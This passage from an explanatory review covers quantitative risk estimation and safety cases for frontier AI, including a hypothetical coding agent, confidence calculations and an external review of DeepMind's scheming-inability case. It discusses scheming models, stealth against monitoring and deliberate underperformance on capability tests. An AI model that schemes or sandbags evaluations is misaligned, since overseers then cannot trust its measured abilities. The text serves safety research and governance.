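Estimating upwards starts from evidence. Suppose the agent contributes 5,000 changes to the code in three months, and one in 10,000 contains a dangerous mistake. The company's tests miss one such mistake in 50, and one in 100 of the missed mistakes eventually causes unacceptable harm (all invented figures). The probability of harm is then about

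$$5{,}000 \times 10^{-4} \times 0.02 \times 0.01 = 10^{-4}$$

or 1 in 10,000. That is four times the limit for mistakes and equal to the limit for everything. RobotCorp could improve its tests or let the agent write less code. Giving mistakes a larger share would not be enough, because it would leave nothing for malice and scheming.

In aviation, regulators allocate a share of the acceptable risk to each failure condition, and manufacturers estimate the condition's probability from component data. RobotCorp's case so far includes only the allocation, because Barrett and colleagues have yet to gather evidence on their proposed controls. They also changed the decision that the case supports from deploying the agent to funding more work. Mistakes would probably be the easiest cause of harm to estimate from data, since ordinary coding errors are common enough to count.

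Even the downward half is incomplete, because it gives no figure for the harm a scheming agent could do by acting directly on the company's own systems. The limit for harm through the robots' code is 1 in 40,000, which is the whole allowance for scheming. The limits therefore fit within that allowance only if the risk from direct action is zero.

The limit also covers only one company for three months, so over a year it allows a probability of unacceptable harm of about 1 in 2,500. If 1,000 companies used the agent and each exactly met the limit, they should expect about 0.4 cases a year between them.

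### Confidence in the argument

A claim that harm has a probability below 1 in 40,000 may be wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) separates the probability in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. ("Frontier" systems are the most capable general-purpose ones.) Its analogy is a forecaster who predicts a sunny day and has been right in 95% of past predictions of sun. The 95% describes the forecaster's method, and it would apply equally if the forecast were itself a probability.

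A developer can trade the strength of a safety claim against the confidence placed in it. Few arguments could support much confidence that a system poses no risk. The same evidence may justify more confidence in a weaker claim, such as that the probability of a loss above $1 billion is at most 1%.

A low limit on risk requires very high confidence in the safety argument, because a possible flaw in the argument can add more risk than the small amount calculated. If RobotCorp had 95% confidence in its argument about scheming, and the chance of harm if the argument failed were 1 in 100 (an invented figure), the possibility of failure alone would add a 1 in 2,000 chance of harm, which is 20 times the limit. RobotCorp would need 99.75% confidence to keep this contribution within the limit.

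Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to calculate confidence for a small fragment of a safety case about misuse for cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each component needed about 99.3%:

$$0.993^7 \approx 0.95$$

95% confidence in each component would give only 70% confidence in the conclusion. A case with 100 components would need about 99.95% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for components that are judgements about the future.

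The multiplication assumes that the seven doubts are independent. Adding the seven doubts of 0.7% avoids that assumption and gives almost the same result, 4.9%. A second argument for the same conclusion could help more, if it did not rely on the same tests.

Confidence in each component has to come from judgement. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and revise their estimates. The 2025 study proposes a version that uses language models instead of experts, which makes the process easier to repeat and inspect. But language models tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. The study found that confidence was difficult to quantify, but that trying to do so could still improve a safety case by exposing its weak points.

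### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. The company argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation, including how people monitor it. Tests indicated that Gemini did not have these abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports on an outside review that took about four person-months. The safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. It also did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.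 Nobody can calculate the probability of severe harm without knowing what counts as severe harm and how widely the model is used, however good the tests of the model are.

DeepMind's argument also relied on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which the reviewers disputed by citing two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

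Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, but the CrowdStrike outage is a clear counterexample to the premise. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, not stealth. Both were mistakes, and the reviewers could not tell whether the safety case covered harm from mistakes. DeepMind's safety framework covers misuse, AI research and misalignment, so an ordinary error with enormous consequences could fall outside all three.

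The reviewers judged the test results by asking how much more likely each result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without the ability fails a stealth test 95% of the time, and a model that hides the ability fails 80% of the time (invented figures). One failed test then multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. The reviewers noted that DeepMind had not ruled out such deliberate underperformance.

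They concluded that the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about how Gemini performs on those tasks, and weak support to the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use. They rated this support in words rather than numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence valued the exercise but found its output of little direct use.

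DeepMind listed several doubts about its own argument but still expected it to hold in the near future. It did not estimate how much risk those doubts added or explain why the risk was acceptable. Barrett and colleagues did not calculate a level of confidence either, because they thought that made sense only after the main objections were resolved. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or written it as research. They praised the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument and attributed the gaps to the state of the field.

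A safety case like this is hard for a customer to reuse. In the RobotCorp study, Barrett and colleagues first tried to build on DeepMind's argument, but it depended on Google's own oversight, which customers do not get with the model. The reviewers' threshold for severe harm was also 100 times RobotCorp's limit of $10 million. Makers of industrial safety components tell customers the conditions under which their claims hold and provide an analysis of how the part can fail. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, which would give customers some of the inputs for an upward estimate.

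### Evidence from a system's whole life

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most safety cases for frontier AI rely too heavily on developers having tested the finished system and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also rely on decisions they made throughout the design, and they keep reassessing the aircraft until it leaves service. A safety case that starts at release can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made.

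This criticism matters more when harm is rare, because a test that finds no harm is then weak evidence of safety. Evidence about training data, design choices and monitoring could strengthen the argument, but it would not produce a probability. Feakins and colleagues themselves doubt that many of the quantitative methods used in safety engineering will work for frontier AI.

They also point out that if the end of humanity counts as infinitely severe, multiplying that severity by any probability above zero gives an infinite risk, which no longer helps anyone choose. British safety law instead requires an operator to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The operator may stop when the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

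That test depends on how much each measure reduces the risk, which can be easier to estimate than the total risk. Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1% in work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems. A developer could use that reduction to compare measures without knowing how often scheming leads to harm. The comparison is sound only if the reduction is similar in real use and in tests.

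### Bands and scenarios

A developer that lacks the data for a precise figure can use a range. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands on a scale of powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A ten-level matrix combines the two bands.

The likelihood of harm from misuse is the product of three probabilities: that the system has a dangerous capability, that somebody misuses it, and that the misuse does harm. For an accident, the second would be the probability that the system makes the relevant mistake. If an assessor can only place each probability within a tenfold range, the highest possible product is 1,000 times the lowest, although the errors may partly cancel out.

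Probability bands are useful for finding the largest risks, but less useful for checking whether a risk is below a limit that falls inside its band. If an assessor puts the risk from RobotCorp's agent between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 4 times the limit of 1 in 40,000. Small risks also add up, and ten in one band can total enough to reach the next. Wisakanto and colleagues combine their estimates in a report card for the whole system.

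The research organisation SaferAI calculates a full distribution instead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, which SaferAI has tested mainly on cyberattacks. The analyst chooses representative scenarios and breaks each into steps. The risk in a scenario is the frequency of the starting event, multiplied by the probability that all the later steps follow and by the size of the harm. Experts first estimate these quantities for a world without AI, then use evidence such as benchmark scores to estimate how the AI system changes them.

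For each quantity, the experts give a most likely value and a range. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The method also works for accidents. If a bank's AI agent starts 200 mistaken payments a year, 1% get past the checks, and each of those costs $50,000, the central estimate is a loss of $100,000 a year.

Suppose the experts are 90% sure that the number of mistaken payments is right to within a factor of two, and the other two figures to within a factor of five. If the errors are independent and log-normal, about 6% of the simulated values exceed $1 million a year. The bank can compare that 6% with a limit or with the result of the same calculation for human clerks, which it could not do with a rating of "moderate".

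Murray and colleagues believe that this treatment of uncertainty lets them make claims about total risk with high confidence, even though a scenario has many steps. The simulation shows how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result, but not the effect of scenarios that were left out. The link to benchmark scores may also be weaker for accidents than for misuse, because benchmarks measure what a system can usually do, while rare accidents come from what it hardly ever does.

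### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act, like the engineering standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it does not specify how to combine them. Gasiola and colleagues found no method for calculating risk in the European Commission's original impact assessment or in its later guidelines.

Ranking systems by expected loss can give a different order from ranking them by severity first. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million and a 1 in a million chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected loss, $1,000. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies an approach that considers severity first, which would give more weight to the billion-dollar loss. The Act also covers harm to fundamental rights, such as the right to a fair trial, and this harm has no obvious unit of measurement.

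The Act leaves much of the assessment to companies. If a system falls in a listed high-risk area, its provider can still keep it out of the high-risk class by judging that it poses no significant risk. That judgement is open to the risk hacking that Gasiola and colleagues warn of. For systems that stay in the class, providers must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but the Act gives no number for that level.

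According to Jackson and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for the most advanced general-purpose models calls on signatories to model systemic risks and to estimate them with "state of the art" methods, but does not define those methods. They add that California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, also calls for risk assessment and leaves most details of the method open.

Aviation rules specify both the limits and the calculation. For frontier AI, the 2025 confidence study found no standard that linked the level of risk to the amount of evidence required, so each developer had to decide how much evidence was enough.

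### What developers publish

The leading developers' safety frameworks mostly rate what a model can do. Murray and colleagues observed in 2025 that these frameworks attach safeguards to capability thresholds but set no thresholds for the risk itself. DeepMind, for example, uses Critical Capability Levels. The confidence study described Anthropic's AI Safety Levels that year as running from 1 to 5, with level 2 meaning early signs of dangerous capabilities.

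A capability rating doesn't account for how widely a model is used. A model has the same capabilities whether it serves 1,000 people or 100 million, but serving 100 million creates 100,000 times as many opportunities for an accident. A model can also stay below every capability threshold and still make the kind of mistake that crashed CrowdStrike customers' computers.

Ratings also go out of date. According to Barrett and colleagues' review, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro assumes that if a model stays below an early-warning threshold, models developed before the next round of tests will not reach the critical level. The reviewers object that developers are trying to improve some of these abilities, because awareness of context makes a product more useful. They recommend that a safety case state which observations would make it invalid.

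Some developers publish numbers, but these are mostly rates of behaviour. Examples include the scheming result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, and OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations, which are expressed as flagged replies per 100,000. Both provide only the middle factor of the product formula.

### The dispute over numbers

Murray and colleagues argue that disagreements about risk are easier to see when experts use numbers instead of words. Two experts can both call a risk "low" when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in a million. With numbers, they can find out which step of a scenario they disagree about. A regulator can compare the result with a legal limit or with the risk from other industries. Mistakes are also easier to find, because if a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and the damage stays the same, the model is wrong somewhere.

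That last argument is convincing for common harms but much less convincing for rare ones. If RobotCorp's agent causes no accident in three months, the probability of an accident could still be 1 in 40,000 or 1 in 100. The probability of each step is easier to check than the total probability. For example, a company could plant known mistakes in its code and count how many its tests miss.

Jackson and colleagues argue that the methods of the nuclear and aerospace industries depend on engineers being able to specify and bound the possible failures. A general-purpose AI system works in open-ended surroundings, with more variables and interactions than any current method can handle. A figure such as 1 in 40,000 can give a false impression of precision, because it covers only the failures that somebody listed. A verbal rating such as "low" depends on the same incomplete list but is less likely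 to be mistaken for a measurement.

A probability estimate is most useful when it is published with the event it refers to, the exposure, the list of scenarios and the range. Without these, a precise figure may be worse than a word such as "unlikely", because readers may compare it directly with limits that refer to something else.

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and report that there is still no consensus on the best method. They compare SaferAI's scenarios with a proposal to set risk thresholds using Bayesian networks. These networks can represent dependence between steps, which some simpler models ignore, but they need many conditional probabilities that experts find hard to estimate reliably.

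A more basic disagreement is whether every risk should have an acceptable probability. Some researchers, using treaties on chemical weapons and landmines as a model, argue that certain risks call for prohibition, however small a developer estimates them to be. For them, the main question is where to set the limit, and a calculation may help show that a system is approaching it.

The workshop concentrated on catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control, so it left out most ordinary accidents. SaferAI began with cyberattacks, and the RobotCorp study left mistakes to another safety case. Yet mistakes provide the most data for estimating upwards, and methods could be tested on them by comparing estimates with what happens. The workshop also listed questions that more data would not settle, such as who should build the risk models, who should check them and how much of them the public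 should see.
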